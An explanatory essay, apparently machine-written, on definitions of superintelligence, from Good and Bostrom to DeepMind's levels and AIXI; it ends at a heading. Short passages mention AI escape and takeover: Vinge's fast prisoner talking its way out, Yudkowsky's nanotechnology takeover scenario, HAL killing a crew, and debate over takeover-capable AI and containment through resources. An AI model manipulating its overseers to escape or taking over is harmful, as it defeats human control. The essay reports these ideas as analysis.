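# What "superintelligence" means: exceeding the best human minds versus instantly inventing science-fiction technology

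## Where the word comes from and its two readings

A superintelligence, often shortened to ASI for "artificial superintelligence", is a system that far exceeds the best human cognitive performance in virtually all fields. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the word in roughly this sense, the ability reading, since the 1990s. Many people also expect such a system to deliver the technologies of science fiction almost as soon as somebody switches it on, such as molecular assemblers (machines that would build objects molecule by molecule), a cure for ageing or a warp drive for travel faster than light. This is the technology reading. The two are easy to confuse because both came from the same few writers, sometimes on the same page. As a result, some people dismiss superintelligence because warp drives sound absurd, even though others worry about it without expecting warp drives.

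The word "superintelligence" is older than the computer. Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to about 1822, and Zinner (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Be Super?*, traces it to a note a Quaker wrote in a margin in 1674. On a University of Nottingham blog, a survey of the Oxford English Dictionary's examples shows the meaning moving from the divine to the spiritual, and then to computers. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, recounts how Alan Turing, without using the word, warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do.

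### Definitions by performance

Most later definitions derive from one by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, writes that he has only ever seen people cite the paper for the paragraph containing this definition. That habit has probably encouraged the confusion, because in that paragraph Good defined the machine and then immediately forecast its consequences.

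Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines, because that is an intellectual activity. Since people designed the first such machine, it could design a better one, which could then improve on itself in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and people now use the term for any feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises ever faster.

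How quickly an AI could improve itself depends on the assumptions made about the process. In an example from the *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, an AI starts out making forty breakthroughs a year in AI design, about one every nine days, and each breakthrough makes it a tenth faster. If each breakthrough also shortens the wait for the next by a tenth, the waits add up to 9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days, and an unlimited number of breakthroughs fits into that time. (In the FAQ's own calendar, the AI reaches one breakthrough per second on 29 March.) This result assumes that the gain stays at a tenth however hard the remaining problems become, and that a breakthrough requires only thinking time. If each one also needed a one-day test run that could not be shortened, the rate could never exceed one a day. The FAQ grants that nobody can be sure such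 a loop will start, and expects it in any case to stop at some physical limit.

In such accounts, the loop usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. AGI is broader than narrow AI, which may beat every human at chess and be useless at anything else. Superintelligence is also broad, but more capable than AGI. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature often uses AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably.

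Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". He illustrated it with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to release. Strong superhumanity had to involve "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what more, but he doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed through a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight.

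The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its present meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills, wisdom and "scientific creativity" among these fields. He left open whether such an intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which might be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do badly at many things one person finds easy. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a draft he circulated online the same year, adopted Vinge's distinction between weak and strong kinds, including his example of the dog, and added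 that the line between them might not be clear-cut.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition that people now quote most, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* explains that the phrase about domains matters because machines have long been far better than people at single tasks such as chess. This definition drops the words "best human brains", which leaves it somewhat unclear which humans a system has to beat. That question is central to current disputes about thresholds.

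Nobody in this line, from Good to Bostrom, put a device into the definition. Bostrom's "scientific creativity" comes closest, and it is a faculty.

### How the forecasts attached themselves to the word

Good was forecasting technology before he published his definition. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined researchers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical successor. At that stage he expected "an explosive development in science", and he explained in a footnote that he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He predicted that medicine "would make giant strides every month", and that disease would disappear and overpopulation would follow. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

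An editor of the volume added a short dissent in square brackets beneath the essay. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them. Human scientists might even keep an advantage on some of them, through clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection is still reasonable. It applies only to the technology reading, because the editor accepted the machine's intelligence and questioned how quickly it would produce results.

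Three years later Good wrote a phrase that has helped tie the two readings together. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His claim concerns who does the inventing afterwards. It leaves open how many inventions follow, which ones, and when, though readers can easily take it as a promise that everything worth inventing will promptly exist. Good also declined to speculate about how later machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

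Vinge thought that developments people had placed a million years off would probably arrive within a century, and he pointed to the novelist Greg Bear, who had pictured the major changes happening in a matter of hours. But he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", his name for the point beyond which existing models of human affairs stop working. Without superhumanity, Vinge wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". So he could picture marvellous technology without superintelligence, which is hard to do for anyone who defines superintelligence by the technology it produces.

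The fullest list of expected inventions is Bostrom's, and its place in his argument is telling. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the definition, now an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". He notes that Deep Blue, the chess computer, fails it. The technologies arrive only in the next section, among the consequences. With the first superintelligence doing the research, he writes there, the likely result is that "any technology that we can currently foresee will be speedily developed". He names mature molecular manufacturing and, as its applications:

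- very powerful computers, and weapons probably able to disarm a nuclear power safely
- space travel and self-reproducing interstellar probes
- an end to ageing and disease, and the revival of people frozen after death
- fine control of mood and motivation, fully realistic virtual reality, and "uploading", which means scanning a brain and running it as software

Bostrom's list does not include warp drives, and he gives no dates for the technologies on it. His most precise word for their timing is "speedily". A few paragraphs later he estimates that going from roughly human-level AI to full-blown superintelligence would take "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". But he describes that end point as superintelligence "with revolutionary applications", which blurs how fast a mind might improve with how fast its inventions might appear. A reader could fairly conclude that the applications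 would also take days.

Bostrom repeated the pattern six years later in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009). He allowed "weeks, hours" for the intelligence explosion, but gave no specific timescale for the technologies that would follow, writing only that all sorts of theoretically possible ones "could be developed quickly".

Other writers supplied the images of futuristic technology. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, had described molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Bostrom cites for molecular manufacturing. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, presented AI and nanotechnology as overlapping revolutions in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, used a superintelligence that quickly acquires nanotechnology as one of his main illustrations of how a machine could overpower humanity. Popular writing then described equally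 extreme outcomes, and *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) gave readers two possibilities, "our immortality or our extinction". *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) attacked the idea of a "God-like" superintelligence as a story that technology's prophets tell about their own importance.

Science fiction has supported both readings. The most famous superintelligent machine in film is probably HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL invents nothing and kills most of the crew with equipment already on board.

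### From ability to device

None of the standard definitions makes superintelligence depend on what it has invented. Merriam-Webster's definition is looser than Bostrom's, since surpassing humans in "some particular measure of intelligence" is enough, but the measure is still intelligence. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane include self-improvement in their definition of "ultraintelligence", where Good had inferred it, but self-improvement is also an ability. Bostrom comes closest in his 2009 essay, where he writes of a superintelligence that "by definition, it would be much better at inventing than we are". Even this describes a skill, which a system could have without having invented anything yet.

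The technology reading therefore rests on usage and on forecasts, and a forecast can fail without making the definition wrong. Good's machine did not arrive in 1978, but nobody concluded that he had misdescribed it. Suppose a system beats the best human minds in every field for ten years but produces no molecular assembler, because the chemistry does not allow one. It would count as a superintelligence the whole time under the ability reading, but not at any point under the technology reading.

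An argument from the first reading to the second has to pass through four links:

1. Ability: the system does the relevant science and engineering far better than the best people.
2. A physically possible design: some arrangement of matter would do the job without breaking the laws of nature.
3. A design that works: the system finds such an arrangement and gets the details right, with whatever measurements and failed prototypes that takes.
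4. A built and widely used device: somebody makes it in quantity, gets permission where the law requires it, and persuades people to use it.

Only the first link holds by definition. The others are claims about physics, the value of experiments, and factories and institutions, and which ones are doubtful depends on the invention. The second link is in doubt for a warp drive, which may not be physically possible. A drug against ageing may well be physically possible, but researchers would have to learn whether it works in people, who age slowly, and then make enough of it. The later links hardly apply to a mathematical proof, because nothing has to be built once the reasoning is right.

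Early readers of Vinge noticed this gap. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies to his essay, described the idea of a singularity as "a belief" that machines' growing power to calculate would bring "an equally profound magnification of our knowledge and power". The contributor still thought a singularity highly likely, partly because the alternative was too awful to accept. The technology reading requires more than that belief, because the last two links must hold and also take almost no time.

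## What it takes to count as superintelligent

The claim that a superintelligence has great ability is the only step in the argument that is true by definition, but definitions disagree about how much ability is enough. They differ on how many kinds of task the system must handle (breadth), which people it must beat (the comparison class), by how much (the margin), and how long it may take. A pocket calculator multiplies far faster and more accurately than anyone alive, but it is not a superintelligence because it only does arithmetic. A system as good as a typical specialist in every field, but better than the best specialist in none, is harder to classify, because no human has that range but someone could still beat it at any single task.

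### Breadth and the comparison class

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed "levels of AGI" that grade a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Above the lowest level, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

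| Level | Standard | Examples limited to narrow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
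| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | The chess program Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system at level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. The step up from level 4 is larger than it looks in percentages. If a million people have a skill, a level 4 system may still be worse than 10,000 of them, while a level 5 system is better than all of them. Level 5 requires no particular margin, so a system that narrowly beat the best person at most tasks would qualify, even though it would fall short of Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

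Two of the paper's principles keep technology out of the definition. Morris and colleagues count cognitive tasks and treat physical ones as optional, and they judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. A system that could do a lawyer's job would get credit for it even if the law barred it from court. The researchers speculate that a superintelligence might have skills no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, but a system could reach level 5 without them.

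The rating is a minimum over "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify how many that is. They expect the right share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. A system that beat everyone on 950 out of 1,000 tasks might still be little use as a scientist if the 50 it lost on included planning experiments or noticing its own mistakes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a related objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality.

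Breadth is a practical problem because AI systems have jagged capability, meaning they are far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals at level 2 for short essays and simple code, but at level 1 for most other tasks. Even a single skill can be hard to grade. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, points out that DALL-E might rank near the top because it makes pictures that 99% of people could not draw, or near the bottom because it draws people with mutant hands, an error no human artist would make.

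The group of humans used for comparison is also hard to define. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), "human level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes how someone can make a claim about AI look true by quietly choosing a favourable group of humans. For example, a system that writes better than the average adult but worse than a good novelist has beaten "humans" only if the comparison is with average adults. The tools people use also affect the comparison, and Morris and colleagues note that a fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a person whose car has modern driver assistance.

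### Margin and time

Popular accounts often don't say how far AI must surpass humans to count as superintelligent. Salim writes that superintelligence is, broadly speaking, "anything more intelligent than humans". *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, uses the term in its title for the stage at which AI begins to modestly exceed human ability across almost all economically meaningful tasks. According to the post, this stage will probably be messy and last for years, if not decades.

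How far a superintelligence can outperform people at a task depends on the task's headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because any careful adult can play it perfectly, and a superintelligence could only draw against them. Second Thoughts observes that computers lead people at multiplication by an astronomical factor. The best chess program beats the best person almost every time, but even after vast amounts of analysis, computers mostly choose openings that people had already been playing for decades. Nobody knows how much headroom there is in running a company or designing a drug. Because some tasks have little or no headroom, no system could satisfy a definition that required a huge margin on every task, which is a good reason for the "virtually" in "virtually all".

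A small advantage on each step of a project can become a large one over the whole. If one programmer's plan has twice as many steps as another's, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive as people at developing AI or a thousand times. The answer depends largely on how often human researchers overlook a breakthrough that their existing data would support, and how often they just have to do the next piece of routine work.

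Neither Bostrom's definition nor the levels of AGI set a time limit, but most people would hesitate to call a machine superintelligent if it needed a century to solve a problem that a physicist could solve in a week. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes time the main criterion. It proposes judging systems by how quickly and efficiently they learn new and important skills, including skills outside the human range, rather than by what they can already do.

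### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three ways in which a mind could be super. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes them roughly as follows:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do what a human mind does, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects working together. People can improve it by adding members or by organising them better.
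- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary tasks.

Vinge's prisoner with the slow jailers is a speed superintelligence, and his strong superhumanity is close to quality superintelligence. Bostrom partly changed his mind by including the collective form, since in 1998 he ruled out companies and the scientific community. Existing organisations still do not qualify, because he requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

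Second Thoughts discusses a puzzle that helps to separate speed from quality. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The problem is to find how far the fly travels. The slow method is to add up its trips, each a fifth as long as the last: 12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 15 miles. The quick method is to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The mathematician John von Neumann, when given the puzzle, supposedly answered at once and explained that he had summed the series. Seeing the shortcut is a matter of quality, but in this story von Neumann was fast enough to answer immediately without it.

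The three forms differ in what Bostrom called direct reach, meaning the tasks each is suited to as it stands. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. A collective does best when the work splits into parts, and it has to spend effort on communication. It can also be slow to react. A large retailer may be much better than any individual at working out how to prevent theft, but it has to do so months in advance. When somebody steals chewing gum, a single employee responds at normal human speed.

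Bostrom also argued that the three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better kind of mind, and a large enough collective could do the same. In a sense, ordinary people already have this reach, since a person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand, including that of a quality superintelligence, though it would take longer than the sun will last. Equal indirect reach depends on a successful research programme and the hardware and experiments it requires. Someone who credits a new superintelligence with everything in its indirect reach is assuming that this research will succeed.

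### Google DeepMind's definition

The most demanding definition in recent use sets all four requirements at once. It comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report whose fourteen authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. An ASI must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To make this more concrete, they set a minimum. The system must:

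- consistently beat an imagined team of experts, tens of thousands strong, whose members coordinate well
- do so even when the team has ten years for a single problem, with the technology and culture of 2010
- finish the work sooner than the team, "say by a factor of 10 or more"

The definition refers to groups partly to avoid arguments about what counts as an individual AI, since one ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A group's performance here means the best that people drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through an ideally sized team or one exceptional member.

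The date in the definition keeps the threshold fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a threshold based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. The group could not have built one in ten years with the technology of 2010.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would pass if it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. As a rough analogy, a grandmaster is obsolete as an adviser to a strong chess program if the program plays no better with the grandmaster's advice than without it. This test could be much harder to pass than the main definition, because people might still improve a system's work long after it had overtaken every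 group of experts working without it. They set the test aside mainly because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete altogether. Even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile.

Genewein and colleagues say that a system that only matches specialists in everything would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, somewhere between AGI and ASI as they define it. So even their report does not draw a single sharp line for what counts as superintelligence.

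### What 200,000 person-years would buy

In ten years, 20,000 experts, the low end of "tens of thousands", would do 200,000 person-years of work, equal to 5,000 forty-year careers. A system ten times faster would have to surpass that work within one year. While working on the problem, it would outperform 200,000 full-time experts with no coordination losses.

Even this much thought can produce more or less discovery depending on the circumstances. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Other participants thought that earlier scientists had taken the easier discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments needed little more than a flake of the material and a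 few wires. A few years later, a publishable result required precisely aligning a sandwich of several materials and destroying the surface it sat on. The commenter's historical figures are hard to check, but if either explanation is right, the next 200,000 person-years in a field may produce less than the last 200,000.

Fusion power shows that work on the scale of 200,000 person-years can leave a technology unfinished. Physicists have been trying since the early 1950s to get useful electricity from fusing light atomic nuclei. An average workforce of about 2,700 people would have put in 200,000 person-years over the 75 years since. Nobody can count the actual workforce exactly, because it is spread over many countries and several rival designs, but the total effort is plausibly that large or larger. It has taught physicists a great deal but has not yet produced a power station. A group of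 20,000 well-coordinated experts might still succeed, since the actual researchers were often poorly coordinated and did much of their work before modern computers.

Such a failure would be consistent with the definition, which requires the system to outperform the human group. It can do that even if neither reaches the goal. Suppose the experts would end their decade with a better magnet but no reactor. A system that designed an even better magnet within a year would pass on that task, despite not having built a reactor either.

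The time requirement is more awkward because some tasks involve physical work. Building a working power station ten times faster than 20,000 people would mean pouring concrete and testing components ten times faster too. Read literally, the requirement brings part of the technology reading back into the definition. Genewein and colleagues can hardly intend this, since they say elsewhere that building takes time and that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It is more sensible to apply the factor of ten only to the thinking, and to count tasks dominated by construction or waiting among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

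People who expect fusion soon after superintelligence therefore need another premise. Bostrom suggests one, that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate‐limiting factor in the development of human civilization". If that is true of fusion, vastly more brain power should help a great deal. By contrast, the technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued that no AI could come up with working fusion in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. These are claims about what is holding fusion back, and defining superintelligence doesn't settle which is right.

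### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

Some people who worry about AI do not think a system that beats the best individual human would necessarily be a catastrophe, so they want a word for something stronger. One proposal is "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could compete only by changing themselves to a similar degree. Supporters of the new term argue that people have started using "superintelligence" for systems that are brilliant at some coding tasks and unreliable at much else, and will probably go on doing so. Defending the strong meaning of a catchy word would take endless effort, they argue, while a clumsy phrase is more likely to keep its meaning because few people will want to borrow it.

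Some critics saw no reason to give up the word "superintelligence". They argued that Bostrom's definition is clear enough, and that a community that wants precise terms should not take them from marketing or social media. But anyone who keeps the word in Bostrom's sense still needs a way to distinguish a system that outperforms any one person from a system that outperforms everyone combined.

A more fundamental objection is that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends on how well humanity has prepared as well as on the AI's intelligence. The same system might be overwhelming in a world with weak computer security and manageable in a better defended one. Critics suggested "takeover-capable AI" as a term for the danger, and building on Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" to describe the AI's intelligence. Defenders of the phrase replied that its dependence on the state of the world is useful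 because it points to two remedies, limiting the AI and strengthening the world. That is a fair point about policy, but the same dependence makes the phrase a poor measure of ability.

Critics also wanted to distinguish an AI that is already overwhelming from one that could build an overwhelming successor if it obtained enough computers. This distinction between direct and indirect reach matters in practice because people could still contain the weaker system by controlling its resources. Others doubted that it makes sense to assess AIs one at a time. If thousands of copies can coordinate, the relevant comparison may be between all of them and however much of humanity can coordinate in response.

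None of these suggestions mentions a particular invention. An overwhelming superintelligence might win with nanotechnology, or with persuasion and ordinary computers. Still, the term "overwhelming superintelligence" is closer to the technology reading than Bostrom's definition is, because it describes a mind partly by what that mind can bring about.

### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

All the definitions so far compare intelligence with that of humans. Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this comparison in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always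 to guess one, which is right half the time, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent would notice the pattern and change its guess.

The measure adds up an agent's success over every such environment that a computer program could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning whatever rule turns its history so far into its next action.
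- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

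An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about 1 in a billion. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't be averaged equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

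Deep Blue scores poorly under this weighting. It would earn a very high reward in chess, but chess counts for little because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learning program would score higher. This program keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter also wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses. So the measure ranks machines in principle but does not yet show where on its scale the best human would fall.

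The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across them all. AIXI cannot be a real machine, because calculating its choices requires K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Finding that program would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some of them will never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs but cannot in general confirm that it has found the shortest. Even if K were available, predicting the results of every possible course of action would take far too much computation.

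The same difficulty affects the score itself. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that it is only "asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value without ever finishing. Building a practical test from it is therefore not straightforward. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language shifts every K by at most a fixed amount, which theorists usually ignore. But a 20-bit shift changes a weight by a factor of about a million, which could easily reverse the ranking of two real systems.

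Even a perfect score would not guarantee success in any particular environment. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. After twelve rounds, the intelligent answer is yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive. AIXI is the best possible agent on average, but it can also be unlucky in the environment it actually faces. The measure also counts turns rather than seconds, so it doesn't account for how long an agent thinks between actions.

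Genewein and colleagues use the measure to argue that intelligence is a continuum, with human-level AGI somewhere along it, superintelligence well beyond that, and AIXI at the unreachable upper end. They do not try to calculate anyone's score, and on their view nobody needs to know exactly where superintelligence begins.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Some critics reject the idea of a continuum. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly's 2017 essay in The Technium, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Kelly asked readers to try ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly predicted that AI systems would likewise be different from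 human minds rather than rank above them.

Brock (2026) argues more narrowly in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that even if we could rank minds, a ranking is not an amount. The Mohs scale, for example, gives only the order of minerals by hardness. Topaz, corundum and diamond are each one step apart, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. IQ similarly only places a person relative to a reference group, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Among others, Brock criticizes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence", a phrase that makes sense only if equal steps on some scale are equal amounts of intelligence.

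These objections are a serious problem for definitions that take an average. If one system scores 9 out of 10 at mathematics and 1 at planning, and another scores 5 at both, they tie when the two tasks have equal weight. The uneven system wins if mathematics counts double and loses if planning does. The tasks do not determine the weights, so someone must choose them. Legg and Hutter stated their weights and their reason for choosing them, but other choices would produce other rankings, and a single score doesn't show whether a system is jagged.

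Definitions that require superiority on nearly every task avoid this problem. A system that scored 10 at both mathematics and planning would beat both of the others whatever the weights. These definitions compare performance one task at a time, so they don't need a common unit for the two skills or a way to rank a squirrel against an octopus. Kelly makes such comparisons himself when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which would make no sense if they were meaningless. So his argument is that superintelligence is unlikely, because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do nothing best. That is a serious point about a single design, but it is weaker against a system that can hand a chess position to a chess program and a protein to AlphaFold, or against a collective of specialised AIs.

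Some evidence also suggests that different abilities share a common factor. Brock discusses the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Something similar may be true of AI. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions, and found profiles with broadly the same shape but different overall levels. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities, while planning and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest. We can therefore reasonably call one of these systems generally more capable than another. But they all had much the same strengths and weaknesses, perhaps because developers train them in similar ways, so a higher overall level does not guarantee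 that the weaknesses have gone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google researchers, assesses ten mental faculties separately, and does not treat a system that lags in one of them as matching human generality.

Brock's complaint still applies to the margin, because "far better than every human" suggests an amount, while "better" requires only a ranking. Genewein and colleagues partly answer it, perhaps unintentionally, by expressing the margin in their definition as the number of people and years it would take to match the system, both of which can be counted. A claim that a system does in one year what 20,000 experts could not do in ten is meaningful even if intelligence has no unit. But the claim has to be made separately for each task, and the figure for proving theorems may be very different from the figure for designing a reactor.

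## What physics and mathematics put out of reach

No system, however intelligent, can build a device that the laws of nature rule out. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would invent a particular technology therefore has to show that the technology is physically possible. Known physics rules out some science-fiction technologies, allows others that nobody has built, and does not settle whether the rest are possible.

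### Forbidden, permitted and undecided technologies

Perpetual motion and faster-than-light signalling are the standard examples of technology that physics forbids. A perpetual-motion machine would have to give out more energy than it takes in, or keep turning the heat of its surroundings entirely into useful work, and the laws of thermodynamics rule out both. Relativity rules out faster-than-light signals because some observers would see such a signal arrive before it was sent, and two such signals could carry a message into the sender's own past. Quantum entanglement links measurements on distant particles, but it can't be used to send a faster-than-light signal, because each measurement looks random on its own and the pattern appears only when the two parties compare results by ordinary means.

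A superintelligence might discover that the known laws of physics are incomplete. But any new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have tested it, as Einstein's agrees with Newton's at everyday speeds. A way around the known laws would probably require conditions too extreme to be of much use.

Known physics permits a Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and catching most of it would take an enormous amount of hardware.

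Physics also seems to allow ageing to be halted. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't require a living body to decay, because it requires disorder to grow only in isolated systems, and a body takes in energy it can use for repairs. The hydra, a small freshwater animal, shows no measurable rise in its death rate as it gets older. This shows that no general law prevents an animal from avoiding ageing, though it doesn't prove that a human body could do the same.

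Molecular assemblers are harder to classify as possible or impossible. Every living cell contains ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, so molecular machines can build to order. But ribosomes work in water with about twenty kinds of building block, and Drexler envisioned a much wider range of products. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat and too sticky to place other atoms one at a time. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers. Genewein and colleagues point out that some arrangements of matter are logically possible but unachievable with finite space and energy. Physics therefore permits an assembler that makes a limited range of products, but not one that could make anything.

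The warp drive is the best-known undecided case. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre found a solution to Einstein's equations in which space contracts ahead of a ship and expands behind it. The ship would reach its destination sooner than light taking the normal route, but it would never overtake the light beside it. The solution requires negative energy, which physicists know only from tiny quantum effects. Faster-than-light round trips would also raise the same paradoxes as faster-than-light signals. Most physicists expect a warp drive to be impossible, but nobody has proved it.

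Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean having nearly all the technology that physical law permits. In his technological completion conjecture, he proposes that civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. If he is right, civilisation would eventually cure ageing but never build a perpetual motion machine, and it would develop warp drives only if physics turns out to permit them.

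The conjecture is plausible, but it sets no deadline, so a civilisation that took a million years to reach maturity would satisfy it. It also isn't specifically about superintelligence, although Bostrom expects a superintelligence to speed up progress enormously. Finally, the laws of physics might permit a device that nobody ever manages to build, for example if the only tool capable of making it were another device of the same kind.

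### How much room physics leaves for computing

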